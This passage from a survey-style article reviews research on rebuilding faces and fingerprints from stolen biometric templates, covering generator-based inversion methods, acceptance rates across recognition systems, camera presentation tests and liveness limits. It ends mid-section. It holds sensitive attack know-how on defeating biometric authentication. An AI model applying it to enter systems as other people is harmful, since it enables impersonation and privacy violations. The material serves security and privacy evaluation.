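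An attacker inverts a template with StyleGAN by keeping the generator fixed and searching for a code that produces a face with the right template. Vendrow and Vendrow (2021), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Deep Embeddings*, ran a separate search for each target. The resulting faces were sharp and fooled FaceNet, but the search was so slow that they evaluated it on only 20 images.

In their 2023 method, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel replaced the search with a small network that converts a template into a code in one pass. During training, a second network, the critic, learns to distinguish the first network's codes from StyleGAN's own, which keeps the codes in the region where StyleGAN generates faces. The training also compares the finished face with the original, by pixels and by identity loss. The table shows the effect of removing parts of this training, measured as the share of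 faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates that ArcFace accepted at a FAR of 0.1%. MOBIO is a collection of pictures of 150 people taken with mobile devices.

| Training | MOBIO | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, pixels and identity | 92.38% | 86.82% |
| Critic and identity only | 82.38% | 80.74% |
| Critic and pixels only | 0% | 0.07% |
| Pixels and identity, no critic | 0% | 0.02% |

With the critic but no identity loss, the rebuilt faces were accepted no more often than photographs of strangers, which pass 0.1% of the time. Training the network to reproduce the same picture therefore did not, by itself, help recover an accepted face. Without the critic, the codes fell outside the region that StyleGAN had learned, and the output no longer looked like a face. So the generator made the faces realistic, and the identity loss taught the small network which of the generator's faces belonged to a template.

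These results are for an attacker who has ArcFace's internals. An attacker who can only run ArcFace can instead use the gradients of another extractor he owns. When that extractor was ElasticFace, ArcFace accepted 81.90% of the rebuilt faces on MOBIO and 77.16% on LFW.

The uncompressed picture takes 1,536 times as many bytes as a template of 512 four-byte numbers, so the generator has to fill in a great deal. The small network takes eight random numbers along with the template. Anything in the picture that changes when only those numbers change cannot have come from the template.

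### Diffusion models, and a face from a template they cannot read

A diffusion model draws a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, and text or a face template can guide this process. Razzhigaev and colleagues date the use of such models for template inversion to 2023. One of them, Arc2Face, was trained on 42 million face images and can draw many different pictures of one person from a single template, but it works only with templates from one particular extractor.

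*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) gets around this limit with a linear map that turns another extractor's template into one Arc2Face can use. Rubab and colleagues fitted the same kind of map between face networks. The paper also reports that more accurate extractors were more vulnerable to the attack. This makes sense if accuracy comes from recording more about each person, but it means that a company cannot count on a more accurate extractor to protect its users.

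Han and colleagues used a different diffusion model and trained a small network to convert the templates. They always gave the model the same text prompt, which asked for a front portrait of a person, so the pose in their pictures comes from the prompt, regardless of the pose in the original photograph.

As a control, they gave the diffusion model the stolen templates without converting them first. The model could still draw faces, but the unconverted templates gave it no usable information about whose face to draw. At a FAR of 1%, averaged over four test systems, 7.5% of the faces from one extractor's templates passed, compared with 83.7% with conversion. For a second extractor, the figures were 6.2% and 77.2%.

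These figures contradict the premise as it stands. If the portraits were only plausible inventions, converting the templates would not change how often they match. The control also shows why a portrait's realism is not evidence that it is accurate, since the model can draw a convincing face from a template it cannot interpret.

### Rebuilding a face from part of a template

Removing part of the template is another way to see what it contributes. In *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) considered a company that splits each template between several servers, so that a thief who breaks into one server gets only some of the numbers. They retrained their convolutional network for each share of the template, choosing at random which numbers the thief had. They assumed that he knew the positions of those numbers and had full access to the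 extractor.

The table gives the results for ArcFace at a FAR of 0.1%. AgeDB contains 16,488 photographs of 568 famous people at different ages.

| Share of template | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.0% | 51.58% | 12.26% |
| 20% | 91.81% | 87.32% | 47.76% |
| 40% | 99.71% | 95.45% | 76.99% |
| 90% | 100% | 96.57% | 84.77% |
| Real photographs | 99.98% | 96.40% | 98.07% |

On LFW, 87% of the faces rebuilt from a fifth of the template (about 102 numbers) passed. ArcFace evidently spreads a person's identity across the whole template, with a lot of repetition, so splitting templates between a few servers is poor protection against a thief who knows the extractor. The rebuilt faces also showed the person's apparent age and sex, though less accurately as the share of the template shrank.

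In a harsher test, Han and colleagues trained their converter on complete templates only, then gave it partial templates with zeros in place of the missing numbers. With 70% to 90% of a template, the 2023 StyleGAN method still recovered sex, age and expression. With 50%, it began to draw much the same face for different people. That standard face comes from the generator and appears when the template contains too little information to guide the output. Their own diffusion method kept the general structure of the person's face at 50%, but below 30% its pictures had visible flaws.

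### Does the template record hair and age?

The hair in Maria's portrait is wrong. This could mean that her template holds nothing about hair, or that the method failed to use what it holds. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel applied Grad-CAM, which marks the areas of an image that most influence a network's output, to their rebuilt faces. The area around the eyes mattered most, followed by features such as the nose and lips. The general shape of the face, the hair and the skin texture often mattered little, and they concluded that templates do not encode these well.

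Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) found otherwise in *Beyond Identity*. They trained a predictor to read 113 attributes directly from templates, without reconstructing an image. Age, hairstyle, hair colour, beards, make-up and glasses were all easy to predict, although extractors learn to ignore things that a person can change.

Both findings can be true, because Grad-CAM measures what affects the match score, and a template can contain information that barely affects it. Suppose a template has length 1, and one of its numbers is −0.1 for short hair and 0.1 for long hair, while the other numbers stay the same. The cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The change in hair would barely affect the match score, but anyone who knew about that number could read the hair length from its sign.

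Training a method mainly to raise the score therefore does little to make it get the hair right, even when the template records it. Maria's long dark hair and younger face do not show that her template lacks information about hair or age. Some of the predictor's success with hair may be indirect, since a template that reveals a person's sex already makes long or short hair more likely. Terhörst and colleagues cite earlier findings that templates hold traces of head pose, lighting and image quality, but none of the experiments here recovered a background such as the kitchen.

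### Adding descriptions of the features

Sharp StyleGAN faces often have eyes, noses and mouths that are too smooth and generic. Dai and colleagues tried to correct this with CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to place images and matching texts close together. They listed descriptions for each part of the face, such as different eye shapes, and CLIP picked the closest one for each part of every training photograph. A small network then learned to predict CLIP's numerical versions of these descriptions from the photograph's template. In an attack, the predicted descriptions and the template together determine the StyleGAN code.

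Dai and colleagues present their method as the first to use information beyond the template, which is true of its training. During the attack, however, the method computes the descriptions from the stolen template, so they cannot add anything about the victim that the template lacks. They do add general knowledge about how features go with templates, and a way to make the generator use it.

The next table compares the method with the 2023 StyleGAN method on LFW, for ArcFace templates and with ElasticFace used in training. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two pictures at several scales, and identical pictures score 1. LPIPS compares an image network's outputs for the two pictures, and identical pictures score 0. FAMSE, Dai and colleagues' measure of facial features, locates the eyes, nose and mouth, describes each by 512 numbers, and averages the squared differences, so lower is better.

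| Measure | 2023 StyleGAN method | CLIP-FTI |
|---|---|---|
| Same-image TAR, FAR 0.1% | 95.01% | 99.37% |
| Same-person TAR, FAR 0.1% | 46.55% | 81.74% |
| Same-person TAR, FAR 0.01% | 17.79% | 51.71% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.2428 | 0.2527 |
| LPIPS | 0.5534 | 0.5419 |
| FAMSE | 0.0503 | 0.0451 |

The same-person rate rose by 35 points at a FAR of 0.1%, while likeness to the original picture barely changed. A likeness score of 0.25 is hard to interpret without the score of two unrelated portraits, but it is far from 1. The third premise is therefore right about the picture, since these methods do not recover the original photograph.

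The gain depended on the extractor. With ElasticFace templates and ArcFace used in training, the same-person rate rose only from 58.61% to 59.56%. The similarity of individual features was also a poor guide to whether a face was accepted as the same person. When Dai and colleagues left out the part of training that rewards matching attributes, FAMSE improved slightly, from 0.0451 to 0.0428, but the same-person rate fell from 72.29% to 64.47%. The complete method scored 72.29% in this test but 81.74% in their main comparison, so differences of a few points between versions aren't very reliable.

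### Rebuilding the face in layers

*LBFTI*, published in April 2026 by a team at Jinan University that overlaps with Dai's, uses six networks in place of the ready-made generator. Four small networks generate the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth from the template, one feature each, and a fifth generates the skin. A larger network, which also receives the template, combines these five layers and adds the hair, the outline of the head and the background. The resulting images are 128 by 128 pixels.

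The team argues that an attacker may have to get past a human checker as well as a machine, which earlier methods neglected. It therefore measured likeness in three ways. Facial Attribute Pixel Deviation (FAPD) is the average squared pixel difference within the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. Facial Attribute Perceptual Consistency (FAPC) uses an image network to compare the same regions, and a lower score is better despite the name. The third measure is a survey of people. The machine results are for ArcFace templates on LFW, at a FAR of 0.1%.

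| Method | Same-image TAR | Same-person TAR | FAPD | FAPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 StyleGAN method | 99.80% | 69.80% | 0.0665 | 0.2423 |
| LBFTI, template used once | 35.30% | 14.41% | 0.0510 | 0.2310 |
| LBFTI, complete | 99.92% | 95.09% | 0.0442 | 0.2210 |

In the middle row, the larger network does not receive the template again. By both feature measures, its faces were closer to the originals than those of the 2023 method, but the system accepted them about a fifth as often in the same-person test. A face can therefore have roughly the right individual features and still not be recognized as the right person.

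*LBFTI* assumes an attacker without access to the extractor's gradients, but the training behind its 95.09% seems to need them. The training compares the template of each rebuilt face with that of the original, which normally requires the extractor's gradients, and the results list the same extractor for training and as the source of the templates. Using the same extractor for both may also explain why the 2023 method reached 69.80% here but only 46.55% in Dai and colleagues' test, where the training used a different extractor. CLIP-FTI got 62.76% in the newer comparison, below the 2023 method, which it had previously beaten.

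On AgeDB, the complete method passed the same-image test 99.07% of the time but the same-person test only 32.99%. The Idiap group's ArcFace system accepted 98.07% of real AgeDB pairs under a protocol with a 30-year age gap. The protocols differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a rebuilt face resembles the person as they looked in one photograph and matches poorly with photographs taken at other ages.

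For the survey, the team showed people a rebuilt face and asked them to choose the original from four photographs. The 156 valid respondents were right 91.79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When asked which of four methods had produced the closest reconstruction of a face, they chose LBFTI 85% of the time.

This is the most direct evidence that people can link a rebuilt face to its owner, but the task was easy because the three wrong photographs were random picks from LFW. If the rebuilt face showed a young woman and two of the wrong photographs showed older men, a respondent could rule them out without recognising anyone. Choosing among four women of similar age and colouring would have tested whether people could recognise the person from the rebuilt face. The result shows that the faces convey a person's general appearance, but not how much more they convey.

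### Invented faces and sensitive facts

A company could concede all of these acceptance rates and still defend the third premise by reading it strictly, as Apple's and Microsoft's wording allows. Maria's portrait shows a woman who does not exist, so on that reading no photograph of Maria has leaked.

But the thief may not need a photograph. A face that Maria's neighbours would recognise links her to the clinic's database, whatever the hair looks like, and being in that database is already sensitive. Sex, apparent age and ethnicity are also sensitive in themselves. Terhörst and colleagues' predictor read age directly from templates, and a company can't dismiss a list of attributes as an invented face. *Beyond Identity* notes that extracting such information without a person's consent counts as a violation of their privacy. Han and colleagues found that faces rebuilt from incomplete templates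 could still reveal sex and race.

The objection has merit when a method fails. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel show failed reconstructions of LFW faces with similarity scores between 0.098 and 0.163 against the originals, while successful ones typically scored above 0.6. They concluded from these failures that their method is biased against some groups, such as elderly and dark-skinned people, and attributed the bias to imbalances in the photographs used to train the extractor, StyleGAN and their own network. Dai and colleagues found that the same method sometimes changed a person's apparent sex.

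An attacker who can run the extractor will notice a low match score and discard the picture. Someone who receives only the picture has no such warning, because a sharp portrait looks equally convincing whether the template determined the face or the generator made it up. The blur in older networks' pictures gave some indication of which details were uncertain. With a modern generator, a failed reconstruction can lead people to a stranger who happens to resemble it, and these failures seem to be more common for the groups worst represented in the training photographs.

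## Whether a rebuilt face is accepted as the person

The fourth premise of the argument for default security is that a recognition system would reject a rebuilt image. Mai and colleagues disproved it for the easiest case, in which the thief feeds the image directly into the system that leaked the template, and the template was made from the same photograph the victim enrolled with. Other services are harder to enter because the victim may have enrolled with a different photograph, and the service may use a different extractor, a stricter threshold or a camera that checks for a living person. The premise could still hold in any of these cases.

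### A good likeness that the system rejects

A rebuilt face can closely resemble the person and still fail to be accepted as them. Tangari and colleagues, whose attacker had only the stolen template, measured image error with the structural dissimilarity index (DSSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and is lower for a closer likeness. The table compares that error with two success rates for an attacker who had other pictures of the enrolled people. The first is the acceptance rate in the same-image test at a FAR of 1%, and the second is how often a classifier picked the right person from the list of enrolled people.

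| Extractor | Image error (DSSIM) | Accepted | Right person picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.75 | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| ResNet50 | 0.97 | 45.4% | 28.1% |
| SENet50 | 0.98 | 92.0% | 73.3% |
| VGG16 | 1.27 | 87.9% | 32.4% |
| OpenFace | 1.44 | 35.3% | 51.4% |

The system accepted faces rebuilt from FaceNet templates least often, although they were the closest likenesses. It accepted almost twice as many of those rebuilt from OpenFace templates, which were the poorest likenesses.

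The last column explains part of this. The classifier always picks someone from its list, so the right person only has to match better than the others. A threshold requires a fixed degree of similarity, regardless of who else is enrolled. Many faces rebuilt from FaceNet templates were evidently closer to the right person than to anyone else, but not close enough to pass the threshold.

Image error also gives every part of the picture equal weight, while an extractor relies on some parts more than others. In the Idiap experiments with StyleGAN, the area around the eyes affected the match most. Suppose that area takes up 4% of a picture. One rebuilt face is off by 5 brightness steps at every pixel, and another is off by 50 steps around the eyes and perfect elsewhere. The average error is 5 for the first and 0.04 × 50 = 2 for the second, but an extractor that depends heavily on the eyes might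 accept only the first.

The same amount of image error can also change the template more with one extractor than with another. ResNet50 and SENet50 were trained on the same data, had similar accuracy and produced templates of the same length, and the faces rebuilt from their templates had almost the same image error. Yet SENet50 accepted twice as many rebuilt faces as ResNet50. Tangari and colleagues found that ResNet50's templates of the rebuilt faces were further from those of the originals. They attributed this to ResNet50's architecture but did not identify which part was responsible.

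Training shows the same gap between likeness and acceptance. *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems*, Shahreza and Marcel's 2024 follow-up to the StyleGAN method, describes a network trained only on generated faces. When the network was trained just to predict StyleGAN's codes, ArcFace accepted 27.54% of the faces rebuilt from LFW templates at a FAR of 0.1%. Adding a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original corrected errors such as the wrong hair colour but slightly lowered the acceptance rate, to 25.98%. Adding the identity loss as well raised it to 85.84%.

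A rebuilt face can score higher in a pose that differs from the one in the original photograph. In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction*, Shahreza and Marcel (2023) used a generator that draws a head from any angle and picked the angle whose template came closest to the stolen one. This raised acceptance by up to 17.14 percentage points. In the longer journal version, *Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks*, choosing the angle raised the similarity score for 98.66% of LFW faces. The chosen angles mostly stayed near the front and did not follow the poses in the original photographs.

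### Why acceptance rates are hard to compare

Researchers use different datasets and thresholds, which can change a result more than the method does. The table shows acceptance for one method, the 2024 StyleGAN follow-up, against one extractor, ArcFace. IJB-C contains 31,334 images of 3,531 people.

| Photographs | Rebuilt, FAR 1% | Real, FAR 1% | Rebuilt, FAR 0.1% | Real, FAR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
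| MOBIO | 96.67% | 100% | 84.76% | 99.98% |
| LFW | 92.32% | 97.60% | 85.01% | 96.40% |
| AgeDB | 73.78% | 98.33% | 60.03% | 98.07% |
| IJB-C | 78.75% | 95.29% | 45.42% | 90.90% |

A reader given only the 96.67% figure would think the method twice as dangerous as a reader given only the 45.42% figure would. The attack does better on IJB-C than on AgeDB at a FAR of 1% but worse at 0.1%, so even the order of the datasets depends on the threshold.

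Raw similarity scores are also hard to compare across studies. At a FAR of 0.1% on LFW, the threshold was 0.24 for ArcFace in the Idiap tests and 0.51 for FaceNet in tests by Mai and colleagues. The first system would accept a rebuilt face that scored 0.40, and the second would reject it.

Some differences between methods are also too small to matter. The MOBIO rates are consistent with a total of 210 attempts, so one attempt changes the rate by about half a percentage point. At a FAR of 0.1%, the 3D method reached 85.23% and the StyleGAN follow-up 84.76%, a difference of one attempt.

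### A different photograph

With ArcFace templates, faces rebuilt by the best recent methods passed the same-person test on LFW more than 80% of the time, but *LBFTI*'s rate was about a third on AgeDB, where the photographs show people at different ages. Checking a rebuilt face against a new photograph therefore offers little protection if that photograph resembles the old one, but considerable protection if years have passed between them.

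This test also covers the theft of a template during login, which doesn't involve a database. Each login produces a template from a new selfie, and Tangari and colleagues point out that an attacker could intercept it. A face rebuilt from the intercepted template then has to match the enrolled template, which came from a different picture.

A thief who tried a rebuilt face on another service would usually have to match a different photograph of the victim, using a different extractor. Most of the Idiap experiments don't test both changes together. They test the rebuilt face either against the system that leaked the template or against a second system built from the same dataset, in which the victim probably enrolled with the same photographs. Jung and colleagues did test both changes together with NbNet's faces, and some systems accepted most of the faces while others accepted almost none.

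### A different recognition system

The Idiap researchers tested both the 2023 StyleGAN method and the 3D method on systems other than the one that leaked the template. The attack should be easiest when the same extractor made the stolen template, supplies the gradients the attacker uses in training, and runs in the system he wants to enter. It should be hardest when a different extractor fills each role.

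The table gives acceptance rates on LFW at a FAR of 0.1% for faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates. "Full access" means the attacker had ArcFace's internals. "Queries only" means the attacker could run ArcFace but had to train with the gradients of another extractor, ElasticFace. For the 3D method, the figures include the choice of angle.

| System that checks the face | Real photographs | StyleGAN, full access | 3D, full access | 3D, queries only |
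|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (source of the template) | 96.40% | 86.82% | 84.43% | 61.71% |
| ElasticFace | 94.70% | 74.20% | 70.37% | 47.57% |
| Swin | 87.83% | 58.86% | 55.91% | 33.16% |
| HRNet | 78.43% | 36.57% | 35.42% | 17.35% |
| AttentionNet | 72.77% | 36.40% | 35.36% | 17.13% |
| RepVGG | 58.07% | not tested | 21.39% | 10.11% |

Using a different extractor lowered the success rate considerably, but even the lowest rate, 10.11%, is about a hundred times the rate for strangers' photographs. ElasticFace's 47.57% is less surprising given that the attacker had trained with ElasticFace.

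Part of the fall comes from the systems' own errors. HRNet rejected more than a fifth of genuine pairs, so it would reject many rebuilt faces even if they were perfect. With the StyleGAN method, ArcFace accepted rebuilt faces 90% as often as real photographs, ElasticFace 78%, Swin 67%, AttentionNet 50% and HRNet 47%. These ratios probably overstate the attack's success, since each genuine pair consists of two different photographs.

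Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel concluded that more accurate systems were generally more vulnerable to faces rebuilt from another system's templates. An accurate extractor recognises people from poor or unusual pictures, and a rebuilt face is one.

The extractor used in training also mattered a great deal. When the researchers inverted ElasticFace templates and trained with ArcFace, the 3D method's rates on the four systems the attacker could not access were between 22.84% and 58.12%, roughly twice those in the last column. Access to the internals of the extractor that made the template often helped less than access to a better extractor. Before any choice of angle, faces rebuilt from ElasticFace templates passed ElasticFace 63.06% of the time when the researchers trained with ElasticFace and 74.77% when they trained with ArcFace.

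All these systems are open research models. *Vulnerability of State-of-the-Art Face Recognition Models to Template Inversion Attack* (Shahreza, Hahn and Marcel, 2024) extended the testing to 31 models with different structures and training rules, and found that rebuilt faces could be used to enter such systems.

### A stricter threshold

Most published tests use a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%, or one in a thousand, which is much looser than the Windows Hello setting. The US standards agency NIST reports its one-to-one face recognition tests at a FAR of one in a million.

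Raising the threshold rejects more rebuilt faces. In the same-person test with ArcFace templates, lowering the FAR tenfold cut CLIP-FTI's success rate by more than a third and the 2023 StyleGAN method's by more than half. In the same-image test, rebuilt faces may pass by a wider margin. The successful reconstructions shown in Shahreza and Marcel's 2024 follow-up scored between 0.60 and 0.75 against a threshold of 0.24, while four failures scored between 0.15 and 0.17. The successful ones would pass at a much higher threshold, but the researchers chose these examples for display, so they don't show how common such scores are.

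*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, August 2026) reports that its rebuilt faces passed the commercial service Amazon Rekognition in 92.8% of trials on LFW at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement. On open-source systems at a FAR of one in a million, between 33% and 89% passed. Kim, Paik and colleagues did not start from stolen templates, so these are not rates for template inversion, but they show that a rebuilt face can be accurate enough to pass at the strictest settings in ordinary use.

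A strict threshold also rejects genuine users, and how many depends on the extractor. Lowering the FAR on LFW from 1% to 0.1% reduced the share of genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted only from 97.60% to 96.40%, but reduced RepVGG's from 77.20% to 58.07%. This protection may therefore be impractical with a weak extractor.

### In front of a camera

In most experiments, researchers inject the rebuilt image, feeding the file directly into the extractor. A thief who can't do that has to show the face to a camera, on a screen, on paper or as a mask. This is called a presentation attack. It could fail because the screen or paper and the camera both degrade the picture.

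Shahreza and Marcel tested whether recognition systems accept faces rebuilt with the 3D method. They showed the faces on a tablet and printed them with a colour laser printer on ordinary paper, photographed both with three models of phone, and ran the photographs through the systems. The phones, which included an iPhone, served only as cameras, so the results don't show whether Face ID would accept a rebuilt face. They repeated the tablet test with the same three phones in the StyleGAN follow-up. The table gives acceptance rates on MOBIO at a FAR of 0.1%, with ArcFace as both the source of the templates and the system under attack. The ranges cover the three phones.

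| How the face reached the system | 3D, full access | 3D, queries only | StyleGAN follow-up, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 89.52% | 62.86% | 84.76% |
| Shown on a tablet | 81.90–86.19% | 50.95–58.57% | 85.24–86.67% |
| Printed on paper | 83.33–83.81% | 51.90–54.29% | not tested |

The camera lowered the 3D method's acceptance rates by 3 to 12 percentage points but did not lower those of the StyleGAN follow-up. The follow-up's slightly higher rates on the tablet amount to between one and four faces out of 210, which is probably chance. The largest drop was for 3D faces in a plain frontal pose, where acceptance fell from 84.29% to 65.24% after the faces were printed and photographed with one of the phones.

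The small loss makes sense, because an extractor has to recognise the same person across different cameras and lighting, which is harder than recognising them in a photograph of a sharp screen. Acceptance fell more for low-resolution faces. Averaged over six systems, acceptance of NbNet's faces fell from 9.1% when they were injected to 4.4% when they were shown on the tablet, while acceptance of the frontal 3D faces fell only from 39.3% to 38.4%.

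The attack also worked on different systems when a camera photographed the faces. With queries only, the 3D faces could pass four systems that the attacker had no access to. They passed 33% to 47% of the time when one of the phones photographed them on the tablet, and 33% to 50% of the time when injected directly.

### Checks for a living person

None of these camera tests included liveness detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a living person and not a picture or mask. The results therefore apply to systems that compare whatever face appears in front of them, but not to Face ID, which measures depth, or Windows Hello, which uses infrared cameras. A depth sensor should detect that a tablet or sheet of paper is flat, however good the portrait is.

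One earlier research group ran commercial liveness software on rebuilt faces in two studies. Shahreza and Marcel point out that the group did not first photograph the faces from a screen or paper in either study, so the images lacked the traces that a real presentation leaves, such as a screen's glare or a printer's dots. The tests are more relevant to injection, where the file reaches the software without passing through a camera.

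Injection also limits liveness checks. A depth sensor doesn't protect a system if a thief can substitute a file for the camera's output. Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security addresses this kind of substitution. A service that accepts selfies from customers' own phones has less control over where a picture comes from.

The 3D method recovers a face's shape as well as a portrait, and Shahreza and Marcel suggest that someone could use it to make a face mask. They left this for future work, so their results don't show whether a mask would fool a depth sensor, the recognition system or a liveness check.

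### Limits on attempts and local storage

Limiting attempts works best against attackers who learn from the system's answers. Kim and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind needed thousands of queries, which often left patterns that a provider could detect and block. Their own attack worked under a strict limit, so limiting attempts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

A limit on attempts does much less against a stolen template. A thief who can run the extractor can check the rebuilt face on his own computer and discard it if the score is low, so he may need only one attempt at the real system. At the rates above for a thief with full access, that attempt would usually succeed if the system did not check for a living person.

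Keeping templates on the device also protects them, because it leaves no central database to steal. Tangari and colleagues warn that malware could still take a template from a phone. But the thief would have to compromise each phone separately, which is much harder than copying a million records from one server. Local storage doesn't help a bank or an office that has to recognise people on its own machines.

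These barriers may explain why the threat has stayed mainly in the laboratory. In 2025, Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* described template inversion as "mostly theoretical, at least so far", but added that this might be changing. The fourth premise is most credible for a phone that stores its own templates, measures depth and locks after a few failures, and least credible for a service that compares selfies without checking that a living person is present.

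The operator's camera, threshold and limit on attempts do not stop a thief from identifying the people in a leaked database, because he can work on his own computer. There he can rebuild their faces, or compare their templates with photographs of people whose names he knows.

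## Fingerprints: minutiae templates and deep templates compared

Before anyone inverted a deep face template, fingerprint researchers had already debated whether a template could be turned back into a print. Most fingerprint systems store a list of points called minutiae, and for years researchers assumed that this list revealed little about the print. Ross, Shah and Jain (2007), in *From Template to Image*, recall that the field treated the programs that make such templates as "one-way". By 2010 several groups had rebuilt fingerprints from minutiae well enough to fool commercial matchers, the programs that compare two prints.

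Deep fingerprint templates came later than minutiae templates, and some researchers hoped they would be harder to reverse. Wijewardena, Grosz and colleagues tested this in *Fingerprint Template Invertibility* (2022) by inverting both kinds of template with closely related networks. The system that had made a deep template usually accepted the print rebuilt from it, but two commercial matchers almost never did.

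### From points to ridges

In its simplest form, a minutiae template records three numbers for each point, two for its position and one for its direction. A good print has 40 to 100 minutiae, so the template may hold as few as 120 numbers. Even this little data can help reconstruct a fingerprint, because ridges flow smoothly and a minutia's direction is roughly that of the ridges around it. Someone who knows the ridge direction at enough points can estimate it everywhere else.

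Hill was the first to reconstruct fingerprints from minutiae templates, in a 2001 thesis at the Australian National University. He started from the core, where the ridges curl back on themselves, and the delta, where three flows of ridges meet. These points largely determine the overall pattern, and he drew curves through the minutiae to fit it. *Reversing the Irreversible*, a 2024 survey by Gomez-Barrero and Galbally, gives his identification rate as 100%. But Ross and colleagues report that he demonstrated the method on only 25 prints, all arches, a pattern found in about 5% of fingerprints.

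Some templates leave out the core and delta, so Ross and colleagues worked from the minutiae alone. They grouped neighbouring minutiae with similar directions into triangles, then estimated the ridge direction at any point inside a triangle as a weighted average:

θ = (θ₁/d₁ + θ₂/d₂ + θ₃/d₃) / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + 1/d₃),

where θ₁ to θ₃ are the directions of the three minutiae and d₁ to d₃ are their distances from the point. Suppose the minutiae lie 10, 20 and 20 pixels away and point at 40, 50 and 60 degrees. The nearest one gets half the weight, and the estimate is 47.5 degrees.

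They then drew lines that followed these directions, starting from the minutiae and from the edge of the print, and stopped each line when it came close to another minutia. The template doesn't record ridge spacing, so they used the same spacing everywhere. A commercial matcher, VeriFinger, compared each rebuilt print with 2,000 originals and ranked the right one first about 23% of the time, or for roughly 460 prints, where guessing would find one. Whorls did worst, because their ridges turn sharply near the centre and the minutiae there do not capture the turn.

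Cappelli, Lumini and colleagues (2007), in *Fingerprint Image Reconstruction from Standard Templates*, tested reconstructed prints on nine recognition algorithms. They judged the images unlikely to fool a human expert but very likely to fool commercial systems. Wijewardena and colleagues list their match rate against the original images as 81.49% on FVC2002 DB1_A, a public fingerprint dataset, at a threshold that accepted none of other people's prints.

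Feng and Jain (2010), in *Fingerprint Reconstruction*, treated the print as a wave:

brightness = cos(C + S).

C, the continuous phase, changes by 360 degrees from one ridge to the next, which produces smooth, unbroken ridges. S, the spiral phase, comes from the minutiae and gains or loses 360 degrees on a full circle around each one. This puts one more ridge on one side of the minutia than on the other, so a ridge has to start or stop there. Because the minutiae are built into the formula, the method produced few false minutiae. It also recovered the whole print, where some earlier methods had recovered only part.

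On NIST SD4, a collection published by the US standards agency, a matcher ranked the correct original first for 99.70% of Feng and Jain's reconstructed prints. Three years earlier, Ross and colleagues had reached 23% on prints from the same collection, though with a different matching set-up. Feng and Jain's rate fell to 65.75% when the target was another print of the same finger.

Reconstructed prints took a little longer to do well on the same-person test. On FVC2002 DB1_A, 45.89% of Feng and Jain's prints passed at a FAR of 0.1%. By 2012, Li and Kot had raised this to 86.48% on the same collection at a stricter FAR of 0.01%.

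Rebuilt prints can also be made into physical fake fingers. Cappelli, Lumini and colleagues (2010) report in *An Evaluation of Direct Attacks Using Fake Fingers Generated from ISO Templates* that fake fingers made from minutiae templates got past a competitive matcher in more than 75% of attempts at a high-security setting.

Even if the second premise holds and a thief lacks the program that made the template, this does little to protect minutiae templates. An international standard fixes their format so that products from different companies can exchange them, and anyone can read the standard. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally rank knowledge of the format as the minimum that any inversion method requires. They add that some systems keep unencrypted templates on smartcards, or print them on plastic cards as barcodes.

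Innovatrics, which sells fingerprint software, still tells customers on an undated help page that "image reconstruction is impossible" from its templates because they hold too little information. Wijewardena and colleagues included the company's software in their tests.

### A fingerprint in 200 bytes

Minutiae lists have practical drawbacks unrelated to security. They vary in length from print to print, and they are slow to compare. In *Learning a Fixed-Length Fingerprint Representation*, Engelsma, Cao and Jain (2019) counted 12 to 196 minutiae per print with one commercial product, whose templates took up 1.5 to 23.7 kilobytes. Their own system, DeepPrint, is a neural network that turns every print into 192 numbers.

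DeepPrint first shifts and rotates the print into a standard position. One branch of the network then produces 96 numbers that describe the texture of the ridges, and another produces 96 numbers related to the minutiae. To guide the second branch, Engelsma and colleagues also trained it to draw a map of the minutiae, but the template does not include this map.

At four bytes each, the 192 numbers would take up 768 bytes. Engelsma and colleagues scale each number and round it to a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes one byte. They also store two four-byte values for reversing the scaling, bringing the total to 200 bytes. The system compares templates by cosine similarity, as face systems do.

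DeepPrint's 200-byte template loses little accuracy. In a search of 1.1 million fingerprints, DeepPrint ranked the right finger first 98.80% of the time in 0.3 seconds, against 98.85% in 27 seconds for a leading commercial product. DeepPrint's figure includes a second step that re-sorts the best candidates by their minutiae. But the template alone produced that shortlist, so it was enough to put the right finger among the best candidates at least 98.80% of the time.

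### How the researchers inverted it

Wijewardena and colleagues believed they were the first to reconstruct fingerprints from deep templates. Their network expands the template's 192 numbers, arranges the result in a 4-by-4 grid, and doubles the grid's width and height seven times to make a greyscale print of 512 by 512 pixels. It does the doubling with blocks from BigGAN, an image generator, whereas NbNet uses transposed convolutions.

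Training combined a pixel loss, an identity loss and a critic, as in the 2023 StyleGAN method for faces. The critic learned to tell rebuilt prints from real ones, and the identity loss compared DeepPrint's templates of the rebuilt and original prints. Training with the identity loss normally requires DeepPrint's gradients, so this experiment assumes an attacker who knows more than the one in Mai and colleagues' NbNet attack, who could only run the extractor.

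The attacker also has training data that few thieves could match. Wijewardena and colleagues trained the network on 447,988 prints from the Michigan State Police, apparently the same collection that Engelsma and colleagues used to train DeepPrint.

For comparison, the team built a second network that inverts minutiae templates. It has the same final stages as the first, but it starts from an image showing each minutia's position and direction. Its training included an extra loss that compared the minutiae in the rebuilt print with the true ones. The team also tried this loss for DeepPrint templates but dropped it, because it did not help the rebuilt prints pass commercial matchers and made them much less likely to pass DeepPrint.

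### One set of prints, three matchers

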